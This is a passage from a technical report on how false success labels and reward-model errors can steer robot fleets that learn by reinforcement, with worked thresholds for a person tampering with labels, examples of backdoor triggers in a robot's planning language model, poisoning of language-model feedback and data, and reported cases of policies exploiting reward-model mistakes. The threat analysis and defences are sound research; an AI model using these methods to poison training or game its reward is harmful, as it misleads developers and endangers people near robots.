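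A remote intruder could influence every signal in the table, because the fleets send their data over a network. The 16 robots of *Learning while Deploying* upload whole attempts to online storage, where the learner collects them. In the 96-robot run, a single link connected the robots to six cloud servers, and each attempt was sent as one record after an operator labelled it. Someone who could write to the storage or to these records could change labels and actions together, which in theory makes attacks strongest.

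The 96-robot system does check for some corrupted transitions. If the program that controls a robot crashes and restarts, an action calculated for the old program could arrive late and be recorded with the wrong observation. The developers point out that this would not cause an error message and that the policy would learn from the mismatched records. Their software therefore attaches an identity to each message and discards messages that belong to a program that is no longer running. This protects against accidents, but an attacker who could copy a valid identity would pass the check, and it does not test whether a success label is true.

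Labels can also come from outside the fleet. In 2026 AGIBOT released an open dataset for reinforcement learning on real robots, annotated for progress, completion, errors, disturbances and human interventions. Developers who train on such public data depend on the judgement of annotators they don't know. An attacker who altered a copy of such a dataset would be in the same position as one who edits a stored log, a case Ma and colleagues analysed for small tasks.

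### Research trials and commercial service

These systems learned from attempts by physical robots, but the published results come from trials that the developers ran. The 96-robot run used fixed stations, where operators reset the scene and labeled the results. *Learning while Deploying* gave each method four hours to learn online.

Some of Physical Intelligence's tests came closer to ordinary use. Amin and colleagues report that their robot made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These tests demonstrated what the trained policy could do, but they are not evidence that the robots kept learning from customers or that anyone other than the company's own labellers judged success.

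Robots have also used reinforcement learning in shared buildings. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 project by Herzog and colleagues in which a fleet of mobile robots with arms sorted waste in offices. Of these projects, it is the closest to the office corridor in this report's example, because office workers use the bins whose contents the robots handle.

The clearest recent figure for a fleet that learned by reinforcement from its own attempts comes from *Learning while Deploying*, which used 16 robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* used 96, but they learned by copying successes. None of these publications gives a number for robots in commercial service that learn by reinforcement from field data. Such robots may still exist, since a company could train its fleet this way without publishing it.

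AGIBOT's account of its own research, *Learning while Deploying* (2026), presents learning from large-scale deployment as a future step. AGIBOT expects fleets in homes, shops and factories to produce training data that would be difficult to collect in advance, but the paper does not explain who would label that data. An operator can judge a few hundred attempts a day at a research site, but a company with thousands of robots in people's homes would need many more operators or have to rely on reward models, sensor checks or its customers.

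## What does a robot learn when its success signal is wrong?

Researchers have measured how wrong success signals can change the policy a robot learns. None of the errors in these experiments came from an attacker, so the results do not show how easily a person could produce such a signal on purpose.

A success signal can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a failure scored as a success, such as when the delivery robot leaves a parcel by the lift and the software records it as delivered. A false negative is a success scored as a failure.

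### Which mistake does more harm

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) compared the two mistakes on a simple task where a robot arm had to move its hand to a target point. The true reward was positive when the hand was close enough to the target and negative otherwise. In one version, the software changed each negative reward to a positive one with a fixed probability, and in the other it changed positive rewards to negative ones.

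The learner combined DDPG, an actor-critic method, with goal relabelling. Goal relabelling treats the place the hand reached as if it had been the target, so even a failed attempt provides an example of success.

The arm could still learn the task when the software flipped a very large share of the positive rewards, but its performance fell sharply when the software flipped more of the negative ones. Lin and colleagues explain that a false positive encourages the robot to return to a place where the task is not done. After a false negative, the robot can still learn from its other successes, though perhaps more slowly. They then designed a reward with no false positives, which the robot receives only when its observation exactly matches the goal.

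Random errors like those in this experiment are relatively mild. Suppose the true reward is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, and every attempt lasts equally long. Flipping 30% of the zeros raises the average reward away from the target to 0.3, and flipping 30% of the ones lowers the average at the target to 0.7. In either case, the average reward is still 0.7 higher at the target than elsewhere, so reaching it is still the best policy.

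When successes are rare, however, the same error rate can corrupt very different numbers of rewards. If the hand is at the target on 10 of 1,000 steps, a 30% false-positive rate produces about 297 false rewards alongside the 10 true ones, while a 30% false-negative rate removes 3 of the 10. This imbalance probably explains much of the difference that Lin and colleagues found, although they did not test it. Goal relabelling also gave their learner plenty of successes, which a robot that receives one label per attempt may not have.

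Real classifiers and people tend to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of outcome. Suppose the delivery robot succeeds in 90% of its attempts to reach the office, but the software labels a parcel left by the lift as delivered 95% of the time. Leaving the parcel by the lift then earns more reward on average, so the robot will learn to do it. If the robot had left parcels there in only 2% of its earlier attempts, this fault would have affected fewer than 2% of the labels, and the software would have looked accurate when tested on those attempts.

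### How training finds a classifier's mistakes

Training moves a policy towards outcomes that a classifier wrongly scores as successes, some of which may look unlike any of the classifier's training images. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, call this exploitation, and note that it can be avoided only if the negative examples cover every state the robot might reach.

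Researchers trained a physical robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. For each task, a person supplied 80 examples of success. Policies trained with an ordinary classifier, fixed before the robot started learning, failed all ten trials on each task.

One remedy is variational inverse control with events (VICE), which keeps retraining the classifier while the robot learns. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training physical robots, offers VICE as one of its ways to compute rewards. The software adds every state that the policy visits to the classifier's training set, labelled as a failure, and then updates the classifier.

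Suppose the policy discovers that holding the mug close to the camera earns a high score. As it repeats this, the training set fills with images of the mug near the camera, all labelled as failures, and the score falls. The software labels the robot's real successes as failures too, but the classifier also trains on the person's examples of success. An ideal classifier gives a score of 0.5 to an image that appears equally often among the person's examples and the robot's own states, and a score near 0 to one that appears only among the robot's states.

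On the physical arm, a version of VICE adapted to reuse stored experience draped the cloth in all ten trials and shelved the book in six, but never pushed the mug onto the coaster. Singh and colleagues then had the software regularly pick the state that the classifier rated most likely to be a success, and a person labeled whether it was one. With 25 to 75 of these labels per training run, the robot succeeded in all ten trials of every task. If each of these figures comes from a single trained policy, repeating the training could give different results. In simulation, where the researchers trained five policies per method, VICE without the labels worked in some runs and failed in others.

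VICE corrects false positives that the classifier produces by accident, but it relies on the person's examples being correct. It adds new negative examples and never removes a positive one. If someone slipped a photograph of a parcel by the lift into the initial examples, that outcome would get the same support as a real delivery. In the version that asks the person questions, a false "yes" would add another permanent example of success, and one false answer would be 1.3% to 4% of all answers. These are inferences from how the method works, and Singh and colleagues did not test false examples or answers.

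### Forty-five false successes on one task

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained *Robometer*, a general reward model, on more than a million recordings of robots and people. For each frame of a video, it estimates how far the task has progressed and how likely it is to be complete.

Robometer's estimates of progress and success were used to improve a pretrained policy on a physical arm that had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. An attempt ended as a success if the estimated probability of success exceeded 0.6, or as a failure after 240 steps. At every step until then, the robot received a reward of −1 plus the progress estimate, which lies between 0 and 1. A false success would stop these penalties, so a robot that triggered one after 50 steps would avoid up to 190 more of them.

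For comparison, the researchers trained the robot with the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward, an earlier model that scores attempts from 1 to 5. They counted a score of 5 as a success. Both policies trained for 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes.

| Reward model | True successes it reported | False successes it reported | Robot's success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 6 | 45 | 55% |
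| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |

The researchers measured every success rate over 20 trials, and the policy started at 20%. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot handled the wrong object. About 88% of the successes it reported were false, yet the robot improved at the task. A rising success rate is therefore weak evidence that the success signal used in training is accurate.

In a longer task, the physical robot had to put a toy or real ear of corn in a pot and then put on the lid. The software moved on to the lid when the reward model classified the first stage as complete. The starting policy often dropped the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often scored this as a success. The robot learned from these unintended false positives, and after training it frequently dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack. Its success rate was still 20%, compared with 70% for the robot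 trained with Robometer.

The counts come from one task, and Robometer's developers ran the comparison themselves. The table also leaves out any successes that the models missed. Robometer's zero false positives depend on which mistakes the robot happened to make, as a later study of the same model shows.

### Success and the wrong drawer rise together

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), who are not the developers of SERL and HIL-SERL, tested in *CriticHack* whether a policy can learn a wrong behaviour while its success rate improves. In their main task, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. They counted a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. They took these outcomes from the simulator's exact record of the drawers, which the reward models could not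 see.

The starting policy was a diffusion policy, a network that generates movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Trained only on demonstrations, it opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. Most other attempts made little progress. The researchers then trained it with PPO for 5,040 attempts per run and tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions.

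| Reward during training | Training runs | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's own training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| The simulator's true measure of completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

RoboReward-8B is a larger version of the model that Liang and colleagues tested. All of the learned rewards increased both success and wrong-object failures. The true measure raised success by more, and its small effect on wrong-object failures was within the margin of error. Luo and colleagues then added three more runs each for Robometer and the true measure. Over all eight runs, training with Robometer led to 8.3 percentage points more wrong-object failures, with a margin of error of 3.3.

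The starting policy, task and learning algorithm were the same in every row, so the difference comes from the reward. Robometer detected that a drawer was opening but not whether it was the right one. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer.

This may explain why the same model made no false positives in the bowl task. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer to give no credit for a video paired with the instruction for a different task, which should help it tell a bowl from other objects, but two drawers in one cabinet differ only in position. On the drawer task, the test that Robometer's recipe uses to end an attempt accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of real successes. These figures come from attempts in a related experiment with the same cabinet task.

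### Why the usual checks pass

A developer would normally check whether the reward model scores successes higher than failures. Among the starting policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most of those failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little. When compared only with wrong-object failures, successes scored higher 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

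A developer would also check whether the robot succeeds more often after training, and it did. Luo and colleagues explain why both outcomes grew with a formula for a learner that maximises reward but pays a cost for moving away from its starting policy:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × e^(score/β)

β sets how strongly the cost holds the policy back. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average for all attempts was 0.32. Both could therefore become more common at the expense of the attempts that achieved little, whose average works out at about 0.18.

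As a rough illustration, let every attempt have the average score for its type, and let β be 0.5. Successes then rise from 17.2% to about 30% of attempts, and wrong-object failures from 14.1% to about 23%. After the first five Robometer runs, the measured shares were 27.4% and 25.0%. β was chosen here to give a change of about the right size, so the agreement only shows that the formula produces the right pattern. Wrong-object failures can become more common without scoring higher than successes.

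With stronger optimisation, the wrong outcome can become the most common one. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a small program that chose one of 24 fixed noise patterns for the policy to turn into movements. In one run with Robometer as the reward, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. With the true reward, the robot succeeded 54 times and opened the wrong drawer once.

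The researchers also made predictions before training. In a stacking task, the robot had to put a red cube on a block, with a similar red cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube in the second position. With the decoy in that position, training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, as predicted. When the cubes swapped places, training eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised the success rate to 88%.

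### The same drawers on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues ran some of the drawer policies on a physical Franka arm with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. They ran three trained policies for each reward, with 40 trials per policy, and the starting policy for 120 trials.

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
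| Trained with the true measure | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 29 of 120 trials, compared with 12 of 120 for the policies trained with the true measure. The difference is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. All training took place in simulation, so this experiment shows that the wrong behaviour carried over to the physical robot. The reward model's mistake carried over as well. On video of the starting policy's physical trials, Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.34 for successes, though there were only 10 such failures and 13 successes.

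The main experiments covered two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs for each reward, and the hardware tests covered only the drawers. The policies were specialised for a single task. After training in the main simulated drawer experiment, they opened the right drawer in only 23% to 31% of attempts, averaged over the runs for each reward. A robot that starts out more capable would have fewer low-scoring failures to replace with the wrong outcome. Luo and colleagues propose a check that developers can run before training and a repair for robots that train in simulation.

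### What changes when the error is deliberate

The reward model in the drawer task made the same mistake on thousands of attempts without any effort from an attacker. A person who falsifies labels by hand can change far fewer of them, but can choose which behaviour to reward.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how many false labels would make the wrong behaviour start to grow. Suppose an honest operator gives yes-or-no labels to the starting policy's attempts, and someone gets a share q of the wrong-object failures labelled as successes. The average reward is then q for those failures and 0.172 + 0.141q for all attempts. The wrong behaviour starts to grow when q exceeds about 0.20, so falsifying about one in five wrong-object failures, or about 2.8% of all labels, would be enough.

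This would make the wrong behaviour more common but not the robot's main one, because a real success would still earn more. The required share, q, rises as the robot improves. If the robot succeeded in half of its attempts and still opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%, q would have to exceed 0.58. False labels would therefore have the greatest influence while a robot is poor at its task. Luo and colleagues did not test false labels, and they describe the formula as a first approximation for full training.

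An attacker might also exploit a mistake that the reward model already makes. In the stacking task, training either amplified or removed the wrong behaviour, depending on the positions of two cubes. An attacker who knew which arrangement the model misjudged could set up the scene that way without changing the software. The arrangement in the experiment stayed the same throughout training, which would be hard to ensure in a busy room.

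An attacker may not need access to the robot to find such a mistake. Liang and colleagues published Robometer and its training data, so anyone can run the model on their own videos and look for failures that it scores as successes. An attacker could also try to design an image that raises the score. The evidence that this would work is indirect and comes from attacks on robot policies, which also use vision models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that one fixed patch in the camera's view can greatly reduce how often such a policy succeeds, both in simulation and on physical robots. Their attack needed information from inside the model. Making a policy fail is also easier than making a reward model score a particular failure as a success.

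An attacker could also corrupt a reward model's training data. Robometer learns partly from preference labels, which record which of two videos shows the task done better. Liang and colleagues generated these labels with software that paired successful attempts with failed ones, videos with instructions for other tasks, and normal videos with versions that run partly backwards. If someone had swapped the success and failure labels in one of the source datasets, the software would have labeled some failed attempts as better than successful ones.

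Some of those labels were wrong without any attacker. In one source, another model had judged which attempts succeeded and mislabeled many of them. Liang and colleagues filtered this dataset with a vision-language model and discarded 45% of its attempts. Such a filter should also catch crude label swaps, but it might miss a failure that looks like progress, such as opening the wrong drawer.

A few swapped labels would probably matter little among a million recordings. They could matter more when a developer adapts the model to a particular site with a smaller dataset. Liang and colleagues did this with one dataset of 10,722 attempts, where about 107 swapped labels would make up 1%. Systems that learn a reward for a single task from human comparisons can use even less data. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work that trained policies in simulation with about a thousand comparisons, so ten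 false answers would corrupt 1% of them. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* targets stored preference data of this kind, but for learning from human feedback in general. The robot studies described here did not measure how a policy responds to swapped comparisons.

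## How much could someone in a shared space achieve?

A recipient, a cleaner or a passer-by cannot add a chosen number to each of a robot's rewards, but they can make some of its attempts end differently, or appear to. The thresholds described earlier give the change in reward that reverses a choice. Applying them to people in a building requires converting that change into the share of attempts a person would have to affect.

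### From reward changes to attempts

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. The delivery robot often meets someone in a narrow corridor. The careful method is to wait for a gap, and 90% of those deliveries succeed. The hasty method is to squeeze past, and 70% succeed, because the robot sometimes drops the parcel. The only reward is a label of 1 or 0 at the end of each delivery, and training favors the method with the higher average label.

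Now suppose someone corrupts the same share q of each method's attempts. Every careful attempt they reach counts as a failure and every hasty one as a success, whatever really happened. The averages become:

careful: 0.9 × (1 − q)

hasty: 0.7 × (1 − q) + q

The two are equal when q is 1/6, so the learner switches to squeezing past once the person affects more than about 17% of attempts. The table gives this threshold for weaker forms of interference, and for a hasty method that is almost as good as the careful one.

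| What the person does | Share needed if the hasty method succeeds 70% of the time | Share needed if it succeeds 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Spoils careful attempts and passes hasty ones as successes | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| Only spoils careful attempts | 22.2% | 2.2% |
| Only passes hasty attempts as successes | 66.7% | 16.7% |

Faking successes takes so many attempts because most hasty deliveries succeed anyway, and labelling those as successes changes nothing. In the middle column, the labels that change always add up to 20 percentage points, which is the margin. Someone who waits to see how each attempt ends, and falsifies only the labels that would change, needs to do so for just over 20% of the hasty attempts instead of 67%.

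This agrees with the thresholds for a one-step task, where closing a margin of 0.2 requires changing each of the two rewards by 0.1. A label can change only by a full 1, so an average change of 0.1 means a false label on 10% of each method's attempts.

Spoiling takes fewer interventions than faking here only because the robot is already good at its task. If the careful method succeeded 20% of the time and the hasty one 5%, an attacker could make them look equally successful by spoiling 75% of the careful attempts or by faking success on about 16% of the hasty ones. False successes therefore do the most harm early in training, when the robot still fails often, which fits the earlier finding that random false positives hurt a robot arm more than false negatives.

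### Telling the two methods apart

These shares assume that the person knows which method the robot has just used. Someone who doesn't know would corrupt both methods equally. Spoiling a share q of all attempts lowers the careful method's average to 0.9(1 − q) and the other's to 0.7(1 − q), so the careful method stays ahead until every attempt is spoiled. Faking successes equally on both methods doesn't reverse the order either. If a share q of the labels is flipped at random, the gap shrinks to 0.2 × (1 − 2q), and the careful method stays ahead until half of the labels are wrong.

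*Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) reports the same limit for robots taught by yes-or-no feedback. The teacher's feedback on each action was wrong with a fixed probability. In both test tasks, the robot learned completely when that probability was below one half and failed when it was one half or more. Random error therefore has to be about three times as common as targeted error to reverse the choice in the corridor.

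Not everyone can tell which method the robot used. A recipient who meets the robot at the office door has not seen how it came down the corridor, while a receptionist with a desk in the corridor sees every encounter. Customers who falsely report a missing parcel to get a refund lower the average for both methods about equally, so they slow learning without steering it toward either method.

Interference can even help a robot. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019), a robot arm that learned while a person tried to make its grasps fail became significantly better at grasping than one that trained alone. A likely reason is that tugging at an object defeats weak grips more often than firm ones, which widens the difference in success rate that the robot is trying to detect.

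The same paper cites earlier studies in which people, especially children, acted adversarially and even abusively towards robots. In the corridor, this could push the learner towards the hasty method without anyone intending it, because a robot that waits is easier to block than one that keeps moving. If children turn a quarter of the careful deliveries into failures and never catch the robot when it hurries, the careful method's success rate drops to 67.5%, below the hasty method's, even though every label is true.

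### When the situation is rare

A robot that trains for 300 deliveries may meet this situation only 30 times. Suppose it tries each method 15 times. On average the careful method succeeds 13.5 times and the hasty one 10.5 times, so four false labels, or 1.3% of all the labels the robot receives, are enough to make the hasty method look better.

With so few attempts, luck also matters. The table shows how often the hasty method would have the higher average after 15 tries with each, assuming that the false labels always go where they help the hasty method.

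| False labels | Hasty method really succeeds 70% of the time | Hasty method really succeeds 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 32% |
| 1 | 12% | 55% |
| 2 | 24% | 77% |
| 4 | 60% | 97% |

When two methods are nearly equal, the learner picks the worse one about a third of the time even without poisoning. Distinguishing an 88% success rate from a 90% one with reasonable confidence would take roughly 1,900 attempts with each method. Someone trying to influence the choice would therefore be adding to errors the learner already makes.

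Choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal methods also loses few deliveries, only two in a hundred. The mistake becomes dangerous when the success label leaves something out. If the label records only whether the parcel arrived, a robot that squeezes past people and a robot that waits for them can have almost the same success rate, and a couple of false labels may decide which one the building uses. Once a robot is well trained, the success rates of competing methods tend to be similar because both are close to the maximum, so a person on site has the most influence for the least effort at this stage.

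These figures describe a learner that keeps a simple average and then stops learning. A learner that keeps trying both methods will correct an early mistake unless the person keeps interfering. A neural network also applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones, which can either correct a false label or spread its effect.

### What published attackers have that a passer-by lacks

Most attacks in the literature assume far more access than anyone in a corridor has. Early attacks assumed that the attacker knows the whole environment, which Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024) call unrealistic in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*. Newer work on robots still assumes a lot of access. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026), the attacker sells recordings of remotely operated robots to a developer, who feeds them to a world model, a network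 that generates further training data by predicting what would happen next. The attacker can query this model and compute its gradients. The recordings must look safe and be of good quality.

The table sorts the main results by whether they apply to a customer, worker or passer-by who affects some outcomes at one site and never sees the learner. These judgements are inferences, since nobody has tested what such a person could do to a learning robot.

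| Result from the research | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| The margin sets the cost of reversing a choice | Yes, with the cost counted as a share of attempts |
| A fixed attack works without seeing the learner | Yes, if the person can tell the robot's methods apart |
| The attacker's effort tapers off as the learner gives up the unwanted action | Partly, because a robot that keeps exploring also keeps needing correction |
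| An attacker who sees the Q-values can teach an action in a few visits | No |
| Penalties several times larger than normal rewards ruin a neural policy | No, because a label is only 0 or 1 |
| An attacker can force any target policy | No, because a person can reward only what the robot already tries |
| Edited logs plant a hidden trigger | No, unless the person also has access to the logs |

The closest published match to an attack by an ordinary customer is an attack on a chatbot. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a single user with no special access changed a language model for everyone who used it. The user prompted the model until it happened to produce the wanted answer, then voted that answer up and others down. Training on this feedback taught the model invented facts, false financial news and a preference for insecure code.

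A robot's customer could do something similar by waiting until the robot does what the customer wants on its own, then rating it a success. Each attempt would take minutes of a physical robot's time, so there would be fewer of them, and the customer would have less control over what the robot tries. The method also works only if the system trains on customers' ratings, and in the robot fleets described earlier, operators usually decide what counts as a success.

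### One bad site among many

When robots pool their experience, false labels from one site mix with true ones from the others. If every robot contributes equally and meets the corridor situation equally often, the shares in the first table apply to the whole pool. The attack that needs the smallest share of false labels is spoiling careful attempts and passing hasty ones as successes, and the next table gives that share as a number of robots.

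| Robots that meet the situation | Attempts to corrupt if the hasty method succeeds 70% of the time | Attempts to corrupt if it succeeds 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% of its attempts | 2% of its attempts |
| 3 | 50% of one robot's attempts | 6% of one robot's attempts |
| 16 | all the attempts of 2.7 robots | 31% of one robot's attempts |
| 96 | all the attempts of 16 robots | all the attempts of 1.9 robots |

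One robot's share of the data for a situation depends on how many robots face that situation, which can be far fewer than the whole fleet. In the fleet of Wang and colleagues, for example, only three of the 16 robots worked on each long task, so one robot was about 6% of the fleet but supplied a third of the data for its task.

Their online runs lasted four hours, so each long task produced at most 12 robot-hours of data. Corrupting a sixth of that would take two hours beside one robot. But about half of each training batch came from older stored data, and if that data was clean and covered the same situation, the person would have to stay for all four hours. With the 88% method, about 28 minutes would be enough. These estimates are for the averaging learner in the example. Their learner, which favours high values, might respond more strongly to false successes.

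Larger fleets also learn better from untampered data. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, success generally rose with the number of robots when each robot collected data for the same time. With eight robots, the policy became worse than its starting point on two tasks. At an earlier stage, when people were correcting the robots, training on a single robot could also make the policy worse than its starting point on three tasks. The developers suggest that the policy may have adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

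Dilution would also protect this system less because it doesn't sample all the data evenly. After a failure, it trains more often on similar moments from the fleet's successful attempts. A failure that someone has labelled a success looks very much like other failures of the same kind. After correctly labelled failures on other robots, the system would therefore tend to select the mislabelled one and train the policy to repeat the mistake. This is an inference from the method, which the developers tested only with their own operators' labels.

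Data from other sites cannot dilute poisoned labels for a situation that occurs at only one site. If only one customer's building has a glass door with an awkward handle, that building supplies all the labels for it, however large the fleet is. Testing a policy on robots that contributed no training data, as was done with the 96-robot system, would not reveal a behaviour that appears only at that door.

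A hidden trigger works for the same reason: honest data never contain it, so they never contradict what the attacker attached to it. This helps explain why a few poisoned examples can be enough even in a very large dataset. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) tested a small vision-language-action model on a physical robot. After training on data with three poisoned recordings, the robot failed every time the instruction contained the trigger word, and otherwise succeeded about half the time, as before. For language models, ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks* describes a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, in which 250 malicious files among millions were enough.

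In both cases the attacker wrote the training examples. A passer-by can supply the cue by holding up an unusual object whenever the robot hurries, but cannot write the robot's actions. Somebody also still has to label the attempt a success.

### Corrupted members of a shared training system

Ma, Etesami and Rathi measured dilution directly in federated reinforcement learning, a different way of sharing. Each participant trains on its own data and sends only its updated policy to a server, which averages the policies and sends the result back. They argue that an attack on such a system is practical because anyone could buy a participating device and feed its sensors false signals.

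The attacker controls one participant's rewards and does not know how the environment works. It trains a private critic on the true rewards and uses it to calculate which reward changes would do the most damage. It then trains its policy and a second, public critic on the false rewards, and sends both to the server.

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a one-legged figure hop. They ran 200 rounds of sharing and averaged each result over five runs. With a small budget, one corrupted participant damaged systems of up to three or four members, depending on the task, but not larger ones. With a budget 100 times as large, it damaged a system of 100 members.

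They also kept the budget small and increased the number of attackers. On the pole task, corrupting a quarter of the members was enough at every group size they tried, up to 100. This fits the corridor example, where the share of corrupted attempts decides the outcome, although it is a coincidence of the numbers chosen that a quarter is close to 17% to 22%. Their proof covers a single-round attack on a simplified form of training, and the damage it guarantees shrinks with the square of the number of participants, other things being equal.

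The experiments differ from a robot fleet in several ways:

* The attacker controls all of its participant's rewards, while a person on site reaches only some attempts.
* The server averages policies. The fleets described earlier pool the attempts themselves.
* The simulated tasks pay a reward at every step, for up to 300 steps. The small budget allows a total change of size 1 (the square root of the sum of squares), which is slight compared with all the rewards in an episode. A false delivery label is also a change of 1, but there it is the entire reward.

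The small-budget result may therefore understate the effect of false success labels, and the large-budget result relies on changes that a yes-or-no label cannot produce.

### One touch that pays every robot

Robots that share a reward can lose the protection that sharing data provides. *Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2025) describes an attack on a team of simulated four-legged robots learning to walk. At each step, a robot earns between 0 and 1 for walking at the right speed and facing its target, plus 1 for touching the target. The attacker places a "tempting" cube in the arena. When any robot touches it, up to ten robots each receive a reward of 100, and the cube moves to another of five fixed positions.

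A robot would need at least 100 steps of perfect walking to earn as much reward as it gets from one touch of the cube, so a learner that discovers the cube has a strong incentive to chase it. Robots that did not touch the cube also receive the reward of 100, and their learning algorithms may credit it to whatever they were doing at the time.

This is a late-breaking conference report. On its published page, the results table is still empty, marked as waiting for the original logs, and the figures are placeholders. The page therefore has no measurements to support the claim that the robots gave up walking properly and rushed to the cube. The cube is also part of the simulation and triggers the reward directly. An object in a real building can do that only if the program that computes the reward responds to it, for example if a reward model misclassifies it as a finished task.

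The fleets described earlier label each attempt separately, so one touch would not reward every robot. But many sites may use the same reward model, and an object that causes it to make errors at one site would probably do the same at the others. A person would have to put the object at each site, but would need to find the weakness only once.

### Whether anyone has done it

A single news search in October 2026 found no recorded case of someone deliberately mistraining a deployed robot, only laboratory demonstrations and attacks on chatbots. Ma and colleagues mention an early case in which a small group of Twitter users led a chatbot to produce misogynistic and racist remarks.

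Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes a recent demonstration in which researchers at Binghamton University planted a trigger in the language model that planned a mobile robot's tasks. When a request to cut an apple included the letters "CF", the robot used a plastic knife on a model hand beside the apple. Anyone in the room could have spoken the trigger, but only someone with access to the language model could have planted it. The robot did not learn the behaviour from its own attempts.

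The lack of cases is weak evidence about how hard such an attack would be. Few robots are known to learn by reinforcement from their work among customers, so attackers have had few opportunities. A deliberately mistrained robot might also seem to have an ordinary fault, and its maker would have little reason to publish the cause.

### Remote or cheap

The argument for treating the threat as remote is that an attacker must meet several conditions. They must be near the robot repeatedly, recognise which method it is using, and change what an operator sees or records. In the corridor example with a 20-point margin, they would also have to control every attempt by 16 of 96 robots. Each condition is plausible alone, but few people would meet all of them. Vandals and dishonest customers are much more common than patient attackers, but they mostly produce errors that do not favour a particular behaviour.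 The argument is convincing for attacks that use human labels to change the general behaviour of a large fleet.

Someone in a shared space might need little effort to change a robot's choice between two nearly equal options. If the options' success rates differ by two percentage points and the robot has encountered the situation 30 times, one or two false labels can change which it prefers. If the situation occurs at only one site, data from other robots won't dilute those labels. If customers supply the labels, the attacker doesn't have to fool an operator. None of this takes technical skill, and *LLM Hypnosis* shows that ordinary feedback from one user can be enough to alter a language model, though that is a different kind of system.

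A recipient in a building with 40 offices would receive seven or eight of the robot's 300 deliveries. Those deliveries would provide about 2.5% of its labels, too few to change how it treats people in the corridor unless the margin between its current behaviour and the alternative is very small. But they would provide all the labels from the recipient's own door. If the robot learned from customers' ratings, the recipient might teach it to approach that door differently, provided it sometimes did so already and its network could tell that door from the other 39. Nobody has measured whether eight labels would be enough to change a large pretrained policy.

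## Which defences work, and under what assumptions?

Some tasks resist poisoning without an added defence, because the best action is better than the others by a large margin or because the learner uses features that tie the rewards of different actions together. In other tasks, developers have to protect the learning algorithm, the training log, the finished policy or the success signal. The strongest proofs are for learning algorithms on small tasks. There is least evidence on protecting the success signal, which people near a robot can influence most easily.

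### Learners whose losses grow with the corruption

No learner can be immune to false data, so theorists look for learners whose regret grows slowly as the corruption grows. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave an early guarantee of this kind for an adversary who can corrupt both rewards and transitions. Standard learners explore mostly in early episodes, so an adversary who corrupts only those episodes can do lasting damage. The method therefore runs several learners in parallel. Some learn fast but tolerate little corruption, and slower, more tolerant learners correct their mistakes.

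An earlier bound limits regret to at most about (1 + C)√T + C², leaving out constants and the size of the task, where T is the total number of episodes and C is the number of corrupted ones, which the learner does not know. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) reduced this to √T + C, where C is instead the total size of the corruption. Its method runs several algorithms side by side, each assuming a different amount of corruption.

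Suppose the delivery robot makes 10,000 deliveries, each worth at most 1, and an attacker fully corrupts 50 of them. The older bound on the robot's loss is about 7,600 and the newer one is about 150. With 100 corrupted deliveries, the older bound exceeds 10,000, the most the robot could lose, while the newer one is 200.

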